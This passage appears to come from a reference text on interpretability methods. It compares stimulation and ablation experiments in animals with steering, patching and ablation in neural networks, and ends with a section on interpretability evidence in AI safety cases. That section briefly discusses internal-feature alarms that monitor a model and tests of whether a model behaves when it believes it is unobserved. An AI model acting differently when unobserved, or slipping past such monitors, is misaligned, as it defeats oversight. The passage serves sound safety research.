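Stimulation sometimes produces a visible movement, such as a fly extending its proboscis. It can also change a judgement the animal is already making. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* reports 53 sessions in which monkeys judged how glossy a surface was, with stimulation in half of each session's 210 trials. The electrode was either at the centre of a cluster of gloss-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that processes the appearance of objects, or among neurons that were not selective for gloss.

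The psychometric function is a curve that shows how often the monkey gives one answer at each level of gloss. When stimulation had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the curve sideways, and in one case it also changed the slope. A change in slope would mean that the monkey had become better or worse at telling surfaces apart. A sideways shift would be expected if surfaces looked glossier or duller than they were, but it would also appear if the current made the monkey favour one response. The sites without gloss-selective neurons help to distinguish these two explanations, because a general preference for one response should not depend on what the nearby neurons respond to.

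If stimulation causes no visible movement and the animal has no judgement to make, the experimenter can train it to report the stimulation itself. Experimenters have stimulated the fewest cells in studies of this kind.

### How few cells can be enough

Researchers reported in 2008 that stimulating a single neuron can affect a rat's behaviour. They first trained rats to respond to weak microstimulation of the barrel cortex, then used an electrode beside one cell to make it fire a short train of spikes. Rats expecting a reward sometimes respond without any stimulation, so the researchers included catch trials, in which they stimulated nothing, to measure how often this happened.

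The rats responded significantly more often when a cell was active, but stimulation induced a response on only about 5 per cent of trials on average. In the sufficiency formula, P(Y = 1 | S = 0, do(X = 1)) exceeded P(Y = 1 | S = 0) by about 0.05. Presumed excitatory cells had weak effects, while presumed inhibitory cells had stronger and more variable ones. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that an excitatory cell's influence was related to how it responded to whisker touch, so selectivity was some guide to sufficiency for these cells.

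Dalgleish and colleagues measured how mice's detection of stimulation grows with the number of active cells. They gave neurons in the upper layers of the mouse barrel cortex two proteins, one that makes a cell fire in response to light and one that glows when the cell is active. The mice first learned to lick for sugar water when strong light flooded the area. The researchers gradually dimmed the light, then switched to two-photon stimulation of chosen cells. With 200 target cells, twelve mice licked on 88 per cent of stimulation trials and 11 per cent of catch trials.

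In the main experiment, the researchers divided the 200 cells into groups of 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 and 5, and stimulated the groups in random order. They recorded during stimulation to count the cells that responded, a little under half of those targeted. Counting every targeted cell would have roughly doubled the apparent number of cells needed.

On the fitted curves, detection reached 10 per cent of its range at about 14 active neurons, 50 per cent at about 22, and 90 per cent at about 37. At the midpoint, each extra neuron added about 5 percentage points to the probability of a lick. Dalgleish and colleagues treat 14 as the threshold of perception, but a mouse with 14 active neurons still missed the stimulus most of the time. These estimates are approximate, since fitting one curve to all eleven sessions puts the 10 and 90 per cent points at about 10 and 45 neurons.

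This is consistent with the single-cell result, a small average increase over many trials. Dalgleish and colleagues add that the earlier studies mostly stimulated cells in a deeper layer that sends signals out of the cortex, and that stimulating many of the single cells had no effect.

The recordings also showed that the more target cells fired, the more of their neighbours fell below their usual activity. The mice could therefore have been responding to this suppression. To test this, the researchers fitted the mice's responses on part of the data and predicted the rest. The number of active target cells explained about 66 per cent of the variation in the held-out data, while suppression of the neighbours explained about 1 per cent.

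In this analysis, the effects of licking could be mistaken for effects of stimulation, because nearly half of the recorded neurons changed their activity when a mouse licked spontaneously, and mice lick more when more cells are active. Dalgleish and colleagues corrected for this by resampling the trials so that each condition contained equal numbers of hits and misses.

### What a trained report shows

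Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells for how clearly they carried the light-sensitive protein, without regard to what they normally respond to. A group of cells can therefore be sufficient for a report without being selective for anything in the task. Training helped make them sufficient. In a further test, the mice on average detected small groups on 17 per cent of trials in the first session and 28 per cent in the second. The 14 mice tested on the same cells in both sessions improved about as much as the 5 tested on different cells.

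Luis-Islas, Luna and colleagues (2022), in *Optoception*, tested how far such training can go. Thirsty mice ran back and forth between two spouts for sugar water. On half of the crossings, a tone and a laser signalled the mouse to turn back, and it got two puffs of air if it went on to the other spout. The laser stimulated or silenced cells in one of several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and the cerebellum. None of the perturbations made untrained mice turn back, but after training the mice could use each one as a cue.

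The tone could explain the behaviour in this task, but the mice also learned another task in which they chose the left or right spout according to whether the laser flashed 10 or 20 times a second. Mice could learn to report the silencing of a cell type as well as its activation. What they learned from one region did not necessarily transfer to a second, which suggests that the two perturbations felt different to the mice.

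A trained report therefore shows that activity in a region can reach the rest of the brain in a form the animal can use. It does not show what the region normally does, or even that more activity matters more than less. The MT experiment is better evidence about normal function, because the monkeys had learned to judge motion rather than to report the current, and their answers shifted towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred.

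### Dentate gyrus cells that evoke a memory

Memory researchers can label the cells that are active while a mouse learns something, then later use light to control only those cells. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, activating labelled cells that make up 4 to 6 per cent of the cells in the dentate gyrus makes the mouse behave as if it had recalled the memory. Yet in the studies mentioned earlier, silencing the whole dentate gyrus impairs new learning but not recall.

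These two results are compatible if the mouse has another route to the memory, as the five-unit circuit has B. A third result is harder to explain. Silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of cells that had been active during learning impaired recall more than removing nearly all the cells did. Silencing a similar fraction of randomly active cells did not impair recall.

One possible explanation is that a silent dentate gyrus lets the other route work, while a partly silenced one still sends out a wrong signal. The review itself points to differences in how many cells researchers manipulated, what those cells had done before, and how long the manipulation lasted. The number of cells also matters for activation. Activating most of the dentate gyrus impairs recall, so an experimenter who stimulated the whole area would conclude that it cannot evoke a memory, even though activating a small set of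 its cells with a particular history is sufficient to do so.

### Steering a model

In a language model, the nearest equivalent of activating neurons with light is steering, which adds a direction d, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activity. The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder, or it may be the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of prompts, such as honest and flattering answers. Zhao gives the example of a feature that is active on references to a programming language. Steering with this feature should make the model's text more like code.

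Testing only one value of α reveals little, for the same reason that testing only one replacement value reveals little about a removal. The researcher should vary the strength and plot the effect, as Dalgleish and colleagues did with the number of cells. The table shows invented results for Zhao's example, assuming that the feature's activity never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, d has length 1, and a program decides whether an answer contains code.

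| Strength α | Answers with code, steering with the feature | Answers with code, steering with random directions | Readable answers, steering with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 9% | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 30% | 3% | 96% |
| 16 | 70% | 5% | 80% |
| 32 | 60% | 45% | 15% |

The result at α = 8 is the best evidence here. The feature reaches that strength without intervention, the answers remain readable, and the gap to the random directions is 27 points. At α = 16 the gap is larger, but the model enters a state that ordinary text does not produce, and one answer in five is unreadable. At α = 32 the model mostly writes strings of symbols, and the program counts many of them as code whichever direction the researcher uses, so reporting only the 60 per cent would be misleading.

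Barez and colleagues list random directions among the baselines for any such method, and recommend checking whether the effect of steering is stable across strengths and rewordings of the prompt. But a random direction is a weak control at moderate strengths. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 1/64 for n = 4,096. Pushing the activity by 16 in a random direction therefore moves it only about 0.25 along any particular direction the model uses. A stricter control is to steer at the same strengths with the directions of other real features that are unrelated to code. If these also produce code, the effect does not depend on the chosen feature.

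### Patching and recovery

Patching avoids the choice of α, because the new value comes from another run of the same model. The researcher needs a target prompt on which the behaviour occurs, a baseline prompt on which it does not, a place in the model to patch, and a measure M. Suppose the target prompt mentions "Marlow Finch" and later ends with "Marlow", so that the model predicts "Finch". The baseline prompt replaces the first mention with somebody else's name. M could be the model's preference for "Finch" over another surname, which Zhao considers more informative than the probability of one word alone. Zhao also advises keeping the two prompts otherwise as similar as possible, since a patch may succeed by carrying over an unrelated difference.

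The researcher runs the model on the baseline prompt, copies in the chosen activity from the target run, and lets the rest of the model continue. The usual score, which Barez and colleagues call counterfactual effect recovery, is

Recovery = (M patched − M baseline) / (M target − M baseline)

If M is 1 on the baseline prompt, 5 on the target prompt and 4 after the patch, recovery is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The patched activity restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs.

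The score can exceed 1 if the patched model goes beyond the target run, and fall below 0 if the patch has the opposite effect. It also becomes unstable when the baseline and target runs hardly differ. Suppose a second pair of prompts has a baseline of 2.0, a target of 2.1 and a patched value of 2.6. Its recovery is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and the average over the two pairs is about 3.4, far from either score. Summing the numerators and denominators before dividing gives 3.6 / 4.1 = 0.88. Barez and colleagues also mention a version of the score bounded between 0 and 1.

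High recovery shows that the patched activity carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the output, though other parts may carry the same information. Low recovery does not show that the patched part is irrelevant, because the copied value may not fit the rest of the baseline run. Zhao therefore recommends using more prompts, ablation, and control patches of unrelated activity.

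A more demanding test patches activity from one prompt into another that has a different answer. If the first prompt's answer is "Finch", the second's is "Okafor", and the patch makes the model output "Finch" on the second prompt, the patched part carries the name itself. If the patch only lowers the probability of "Okafor", the patched part may carry only a signal that some name belongs there.

### Copying in and copying out

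Patching can be done in either direction, and the results can differ completely. Copying a unit in puts its target value into the baseline run, where the other routes to the behaviour are off. Copying it out puts its baseline value into the target run, where those routes are on. The table shows how much of the behaviour appears or disappears with different wiring.

| Wiring | Copy one unit in: share restored | Copy two units in: share restored | Copy one unit out: share lost | Copy two units out: share lost |
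|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B each add half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Copying in identifies the inputs of an OR gate but not those of an AND gate, and copying out does the reverse. The two tests agree only when the contributions are additive. A recovery of 1 for A therefore means that A is enough to produce the behaviour when nothing else is working, but it does not measure how much the behaviour depends on A when everything is working.

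The last row is the hardest case. If any two of three units are enough, copying one in won't produce the behaviour, and copying one out leaves two in place, which is still enough. A researcher who runs both tests on each unit separately will find nothing, and has to patch pairs. The neurons that Dalgleish and colleagues stimulated seem to behave similarly. Their curve is nearly flat at very small numbers of cells and flat again above about 40, so adding one cell to an otherwise quiet cortex, or removing one from a group of 100, should make almost no difference.

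### Keeping a group and replacing everything else

For sufficiency in isolation, where only a chosen group of units S works normally, the score of Barez and colleagues is

Sufficiency in isolation = (M with everything outside S replaced) / (M intact)

If the margin for the right answer is 4 in the intact model and 3 with only S working normally, the sufficiency score is 0.75. The necessity score from the previous section, applied to everything outside S, is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The two scores always add up to 1 because they come from the same experiment. Sufficiency in isolation is therefore a removal test on the rest of the model, and it has the same problems as other removal tests, including the choice of replacement values.

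Like the necessity score, the sufficiency score S treats M = 0 as no behaviour. Suppose the model still prefers the right answer by a margin of 1 when the researcher replaces the activity of every unit, perhaps because the right answer is the more common word. A group with no units would then score 0.25. Subtracting this margin from both the numerator and the denominator gives (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. Comparing S with the scores of random groups of the same size, as Barez and colleagues advise, would reveal the same problem.

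Testing a unit in isolation can help show which other units it needs. The prediction of "Finch" relies on an induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. In a small two-layer model, the induction head cannot do this alone because it depends on a head in the first layer that writes, at each position, which word came before. According to Barez and colleagues, the two kinds of head together are sufficient for the behaviour in that model.

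Some automatic methods search for such groups by removing connections one at a time and keeping each removal that leaves the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues note that the result depends on the order of removal. In the five-unit circuit, a search that tries removing A first will keep B and D, while one that tries removing B first will keep A and D. Both groups pass the isolation test, but neither is the whole circuit that responds to the stimulus. Barez and colleagues add that the groups researchers find in practice typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

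### When an evoked behaviour misleads

Setting a unit to a level it never reaches on its own may reveal little about normal operation. Experimenters can record the unit on a large set of ordinary inputs and keep the intervention within the range observed, or at least report where that range ends. Keeping an intervention realistic is harder with several units. Two features may each be at a normal strength, but if they never occur together in real text, later parts of the model still receive an unfamiliar input. Patched values can also create such combinations.

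Activating one unit may also activate others whose directions overlap with it. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0), and a later unit reads the activity along (0.6, 0.8) and responds when the result exceeds 5. When feature 1 has its normal activity of 4, the later unit reads 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and does not respond. When the researcher steers feature 1 to 20, the later unit reads 12 and responds, although nothing that it normally responds to is present. Zhao explains that models can store more features than they have dimensions because only a few are active at once, so the interference usually stays small. Strong steering can make it large. The researcher can detect these side effects by recording which other features change, and can test whether they matter by holding those features at their original values while steering.

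Activating a unit may also produce the behaviour for a different reason than usual. Suppose steering with a feature labelled "harmful request" makes a model refuse more often. The model may be treating ordinary requests as harmful, or the steering may have garbled the request so badly that the model declines to answer. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two, so a safety case that relied on the count could rest on the wrong explanation. The wording of the refusals would help distinguish them, as would comparing activity in later layers during steered and natural refusals. The equivalent in animals is to record from the areas that receive the signal and compare their activity during evoked and spontaneous behaviour.

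Finally, an intervention can open a route that the system does not normally use. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the 6 per cent of cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, that had been active while mice were in a place where they received cocaine. Other CA1 cells that had been quiet became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. Activating a unit can also make quiet cells active, as unit E illustrates.

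Patching a direction can turn on a unit that is otherwise always off, even though every copied value comes from a real run. Suppose unit C responds to the stimulus but has no effect, while unit E is always off but would produce the behaviour if it were on. Their activities (C, E) are (1, 0) with the stimulus and (0, 0) without it. A researcher looking for a feature might choose the direction that weights C and E equally, d = (1, 1)/√2, because activity along it is 0.71 with the stimulus and 0 without it. Copying only this component into the run without the stimulus changes the activities from (0, 0) to 0.71 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5). If 0.5 is enough to turn E on, the behaviour appears.

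The feature is now selective, and patching it produces the behaviour, but neither C nor E contributes to the circuit's response to the stimulus. Copying the complete activity of both units shows the error, because it changes the pair to (1, 0), which leaves E off, and the behaviour does not occur.

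## Whether selectivity predicts causal importance in artificial networks

In the five-unit circuit, A is selective but has a backup, and C is selective but does nothing. That circuit was designed to make a point, though, and a strong response could still be a reasonable guide to what a unit does in a trained network. Several teams have tested this by measuring units' selectivity and then removing them. Some found that selective units matter no more than others, or even less, and some found that they matter more. Most of the disagreement comes from what the teams removed and how they measured the damage.

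### Class-selective units in image networks

The argument began when Morcos and colleagues scored units in image classifiers with the class selectivity index and then removed them, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it lowered overall accuracy. Networks with more selective units also did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so the researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information, which credits such units, and got similar results.

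*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou and colleagues, reopened the question by measuring accuracy on each class separately, and found that selectivity predicted a unit's importance reasonably well by that measure. According to Leavitt and Morcos, removing a class-selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the one the unit preferred, and often raised accuracy on other classes enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

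Suppose a network sorts pictures into 100 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on juncos, a kind of small bird, from 80 to 60 per cent. That drop alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, and an average gain of about 0.2 points across the other 99 classes would cancel it. Such gains are plausible because a unit that favours juncos probably responds a little to other small birds, so removing it may stop the network from mistaking some of them for juncos.

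Overall accuracy also understates the importance of selective units for a simpler reason. If a unit is silent on 99 of the 100 classes, setting it to zero cannot change the network's answers on any of them. Even if the network could not recognise a single junco without the unit, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. Removing a unit that is active on every picture, however, can lower accuracy on every class. A ranking by overall accuracy will therefore tend to place the most selective units near the bottom, however much each one matters to its own class. So the two findings from 2018 are compatible.

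Removing units one at a time can also be misleading, because several units may carry information about the same class, and then none of them looks important alone. Leavitt and Morcos describe work by Amjad and colleagues, who agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed units individually but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many units cumulatively.

### Training a network to be less selective

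Removing units from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity index)

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. With α = 0, an 18-layer network reached 51.6 per cent accuracy on a set of small photographs, with a mean selectivity index of 0.35. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, the index was only 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. On a second, easier set of pictures, another network lost only about 2 per cent in accuracy when the penalty pushed its selectivity nearly to zero. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest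 value they tried, and at α = 5 the first network's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combination in each layer. The penalty reduced the selectivity of these combinations too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

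They conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to classify images. Both terms describe selectivity across the whole network, so they mean something different here than in a claim about one unit. "Not necessary" means that a network can learn the task some other way, much as mice that lost the barrel cortex before training could learn the whisker task normally. An ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. "Not sufficient" means that more selectivity did not improve accuracy. They did not test sufficiency by activating individual units.

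The importance of selective units may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed a 50-layer network as it learned to classify ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. In the earlier layers, it then dropped within the next three to five passes and settled slowly. If selective units matter mostly in that early phase, as the title suggests, then removing them from the finished network would miss their main effect. But Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training, and their networks learned without much of it. Early selectivity is therefore not necessary in general, though it may matter more in larger networks trained on harder data.

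### Selective units that are also active

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four image networks already trained on ImageNet. For one class and one layer at a time, they divided the units into four equal bands by selectivity, measured as the difference between their mean response to that class and to other classes. They then divided each band into four by average activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They set the activity of one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

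They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from a group's activity. Probes worked best on groups at either extreme of selectivity, including units that respond less to the class than to everything else. Removing a group on which a probe worked well often made no difference to the network.

On average, removing the group of units that was both the most selective and the most active caused the largest losses in all four networks. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group pushed the correct class down by nearly 300 places for bookcases, but for juncos, removing any one group in any layer pushed it down by no more than 60. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship because they ranked units by selectivity alone and so averaged strong effects with weak ones.

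Part of this result follows from the method, since setting barely active units to zero hardly changes the network. But activity alone does not explain it, because in AlexNet and VGG16 the highly active groups that were not selective contributed little. (In the other two networks, several other groups mattered as well.)

### Features for names in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested a small language model, GPT-2 Small, in five stages, from stating hypotheses in advance to estimating the cost of a monitor. The task, taken from the early work on self-repair, was to complete a sentence that mentions two names with the one that appears only once. The model chose the correct name on every unmodified test prompt, by an average margin of about 3.7 over the other name.

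Munigety trained a small autoencoder on the model's activity at the last word. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature had an average activation between 30 and 52 when that name was the right answer and between 0 and 7 when it was the wrong one. Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and barely changed it on other prompts. Removing fifteen such features reduced the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the model has other ways to reach it.

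This test does not establish that explanation, though it may be right. The ten features that Munigety lists individually belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer. Removing all ten therefore takes one relevant feature away from about ten prompts in sixteen and none from the rest. The ten separate losses in Munigety's table add up to 6.51. Spread evenly over sixteen names, that gives an expected average loss of 0.41, and the measured loss with all ten removed was 0.39. The experiment was thus close to removing one feature at a time on different prompts, and it hardly tested whether anything compensates for a missing feature. To find out what compensates for Mary's feature, one would have to remove every feature that favours "Mary" and test the model on prompts where Mary is the answer.

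The 98 per cent figure is also an insensitive measure, because the model gives a wrong answer only when the margin falls below zero. Reducing a margin of 3.7 by 0.67 will rarely make it negative.

Munigety also compared the features by selectivity ratio, which is a feature's activity when its name is the right answer divided by its activity when the name is the wrong one. The ratio ranged from 5 for Dan to 322 for Sid. Removing Sid's feature caused a drop of 0.34, whereas removing Jane's, with a ratio of 19, caused a drop of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between the ratio and the size of the drop was −0.56, so Munigety infers that selecting features by ratio may favor the wrong ones.

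Ten features are too few to support a negative relationship. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. Three features with very high ratios produce the negative correlation, and among the other seven the correlation is about +0.5. In another of Munigety's tests on the original kind of prompt, removing Sid's feature had an effect of 0.85, nearly as large as the 0.92 for Mary's. In these data, however, a very high ratio did not indicate a large effect. This is unsurprising, since a feature gets such a ratio by being almost inactive on the wrong name, which has little to do with how strongly it promotes the right one.

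After the sentences were reworded, the features still fired almost as strongly, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for Sid's feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Checking only whether the features still responded to their names would not have revealed this drop. The effect of a single attention head in the tenth of the model's twelve layers changed much less. Copying its output from a run with the right names into a run with other names restored the whole preference in the original sentences (a recovery of 1.02) and 0.96 of it in the reworded ones.

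### Features for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest features they could find, which each stand for one word in the model's vocabulary and its close variants. They removed these features in eight pairings of a language model with a set of autoencoders. Seven of the pairings covered every layer of the model, 208 layers in total. For these tests they chose features by matching each feature's direction to the model's internal vectors for words, not by recording activity. For one model, they confirmed that all 2,872 chosen features fired on the expected word at least once.

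They compared each feature with random features from the same autoencoder whose average activity was within a factor of two of its own. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing a single-word feature lowered the model's score for that word more than removing the controls did. Because the controls were matched for activity, which Hayne and colleagues could not arrange, this is good evidence that single-word features tend to have a causal effect in the expected direction.

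"Necessary", in the title, is a strong word for that effect. Just over half of the features were for ordinary content nouns. Removing one of these lowered the score by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.52 for digits and numbers, and only 13 per cent of them changed it by more than 0.1. The score is also not a direct measure of behaviour. A single-word feature normally fires on the word it stands for, when the model is already predicting what comes next, so the test seems mostly to measure the model's tendency to repeat a word immediately.

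The outcome also depended on the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues ran the same test with two autoencoders on Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one and in 18 of 25 with the other. A claim that the model needs its feature for some word would therefore have to specify which autoencoder supplied the feature. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the ablation whenever the autoencoder changes.

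Removing late-layer features damaged the word's score 13 to 30 times more than removing early-layer features, but removing the early ones disrupted subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much. Measuring importance only at the output will therefore underrate early features.

### A unit and the direction it shares

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives the clearest case of a selective unit that the model can do without. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which a quarter of each feed-forward layer, the part that contains the artificial neurons, consists of units with an explicit logical form. Each unit checks two conditions and, depending on its type, fires either when both hold or when only the first does. One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo".

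Removing that unit's output changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Reversing the unit's second condition changed the loss just as little. Oskin then projected the direction that the unit represents out of the layer's output, which removes the same signal from every unit that carries it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction. For a unit that marks the ends of sentences, the increase was 228 times as large as for a random direction, and it was more than four times as large at the relevant positions as elsewhere.

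Oskin's explanation is that training spreads each feature over many units, so no single unit is needed. A unit's firing is still good evidence that the model is using the feature, so a unit can be useful for monitoring even when intervening on it has no effect.

The ratios need careful interpretation because a random direction is a weak control, as in steering. Removing one has almost no effect, so an effect 148 times as large may still be modest. The projection may also have removed parts of other features that overlap with the direction. Another of Oskin's controls shows how much the comparison matters. Removing all the logical units from every layer raised the loss by 5.16 nats, but by the end of training, removing equally many ordinary units raised it by 4.63. The layers also compensated for one another, since removing the logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by only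 about 3.5 nats in total.

### Parts that every task needs

In all these studies, researchers found a selective unit and then asked whether it mattered. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead identified the parts that seemed to matter for a task and then asked whether those parts were specific to it. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, school science questions and the task with the names.

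For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 per cent of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, and once with individual neurons. The table gives the results for one of their two methods of estimating contributions.

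| | Heads and blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Heads and blocks of neurons recur from example to example, and removing them usually does more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. But the damage is no worse for the task they came from than for an unrelated one. In one of the models, a version of Meta's Llama, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were blocks of neurons. Removing a circuit of individual neurons damages its own task far more than others, but these circuits leave out nearly all the neurons that matter for any particular example. The second method gave the same contrast, with a slightly larger gap for heads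 and blocks (5.4 points). In a smaller test on one model, autoencoder features behaved like neurons.

There were exceptions in both directions. Removing the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the name task, removing the circuit of neurons left accuracy unchanged. The logic puzzles had a stable circuit of heads and blocks, but the models hardly needed it.

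The method used to estimate importance also affects which parts are selected. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits of heads and blocks for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits for two different tasks found with one of these methods overlapped more, by 0.56. It is risky to call a set of parts "the circuit for addition" when a second, equally reasonable method finds a rather different set.

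### One signal in ten units

A constructed example shows how the same units can lead to most of these conclusions. Suppose ten units respond identically to the name "Mary". Each adds 0.5 to the margin in favour of "Mary", and the rest of the model subtracts 1, so the margin is 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4. The necessity score is the share of the margin lost by removing units.

| What the researcher removes | Margin | Necessity score | Answer |
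|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 3.5 | 0.125 | Right |
| Five units | 1.5 | 0.625 | Right |
| Nine units | −0.5 | 1.125 | Wrong |
| The direction that all ten share | −1 | 1.25 | Wrong |
| One unit for "Mary" and one for each of nine other names | 3.5 | 0.125 | Right |

All ten units are equally selective, so selectivity cannot explain why the results differ. Redundancy makes the first removal look harmless. Removing enough units overcomes this redundancy, but only if those units serve the same answer, as the last row shows. The choice of measure matters most in the second row, where the model has lost well over half of its preference but its accuracy has not changed. The level of description determines whether the researcher removes a single carrier of the signal or the signal itself. If other parts of the model compensate, as in self-repair, the margins will fall by less than the table shows.

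In most of this work, selectivity seems to predict what a model will lose when a unit is removed. When Munigety removed a feature for a name, the model lost its preference for that name and hardly any other. Zhou and colleagues found losses in particular classes, though not always the expected ones. The size of the loss depends on other things, including how active the unit is and how many others carry the same signal. Researchers could reasonably rank units by selectivity and activity together to choose which to test, but they have to remove a unit or group of units to claim that a model depends on it.

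### The eight combinations

A unit can be selective or not, necessary or not, and sufficient or not, which makes eight combinations. The table gives a constructed example and the best real example of each, counting a substantial effect as a yes. "Sufficient" here means that activating the unit is enough to produce the effect.

| Selective | Necessary | Sufficient | Constructed example | Real example |
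|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A and B as a pair | Area MT in monkeys that judge motion. Silencing it impaired their judgement, and stimulating it shifted their answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | One input of an AND gate | None known |
| Yes | No | Yes | A | The head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small that copies the right name. Other heads partly replace it |
| Yes | No | No | C | Oskin's unit for function words, though nobody tried driving it hard |
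| No | Yes | No | D | None confirmed. The closest are the blocks of neurons that all six of Li and Subramani's tasks share |
| No | Yes | Yes | A unit with constant activity 1, where the behaviour needs the stimulus and the unit to add up to 2 | None known |
| No | No | Yes | E | Cells in the mouse's barrel cortex, chosen without regard to what they respond to, whose activation mice learned to report |
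| No | No | No | A unit with constant activity and no outgoing connections | Probably the control cells near the fruit fly's Fdg neurons, which had no effect when researchers heated or killed them. Nobody has shown that they ignore sugar |

Some of the real entries could move to other rows. Area LIP would have been a candidate for the fourth row in 2016, when silencing it seemed to change nothing, but silencing more of it later biased the choices of all four monkeys. The barrel-cortex cells fit the seventh row only loosely. The behaviour is a report of the stimulation itself, so it has no ordinary occasion on which one could test the effect of removing the cells.

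The second row lacks a real case partly because one is hard to prove. Activating the unit must fail to produce the effect, but that can also happen because the experimenter drove the unit too weakly or because it was already at its maximum. The induction head in a two-layer model is a likely candidate, since it cannot copy a word without the first-layer head that supplies its input, but someone would have to test this by activating it alone on suitable prompts. The sixth row cannot occur in an all-or-nothing circuit, so a real example would have to be a unit whose activity varies by degree.

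The lower half of the table has few entries for a different reason. Researchers usually find units by looking for a strong response, so they seldom test units without one. Li and Subramani chose parts by their estimated effect, but they neither activated those parts nor recorded how their activity varied with the input. Doing both for a sample of the shared blocks would show whether any belong in the fifth or sixth row.

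## Which safety arguments need which claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Some of the evidence can come from inside the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes such evidence as linking internal mechanisms to observable safety behaviour, and asks reviewers to check qualities such as its independence, coverage and representativeness. A developer can use evidence about a unit to argue for safety in at least four ways, and each requires a different claim about the unit.

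| Argument | In the developer's words | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "The model will not do it without this feature firing" | The feature fires on nearly every occurrence in deployment and seldom otherwise |
| Removal | "We disabled the feature, so it cannot happen" | Every route to the behaviour needs the feature, and little else does |
| Test by activation | "We made the model believe it was unobserved, and it behaved" | Activating the feature produces that belief, at a strength the feature reaches on its own |
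| Absence | "We found no feature for it" | The search was complete, and the behaviour cannot occur without a feature of its own |

The division into four is this reference's own, as are the derivations and calculations that follow except where the text credits a source. The next section checks a published sketch by Anthropic against these requirements.

### An alarm

An alarm reads the unit's activity while the model runs, and stops the model or calls a person when the unit fires. It doesn't change the unit, so the unit does not have to cause anything. The unit's coverage, which here means the share of occurrences of the behaviour on which it fires, P(X = 1 | Y = 1), has to be close to 1. The remaining share is the miss rate. The unit must also stay inactive on nearly all other inputs, because false alarms can outnumber true ones when the behaviour is rare, as in the earlier example with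 one target in 10,000 inputs.

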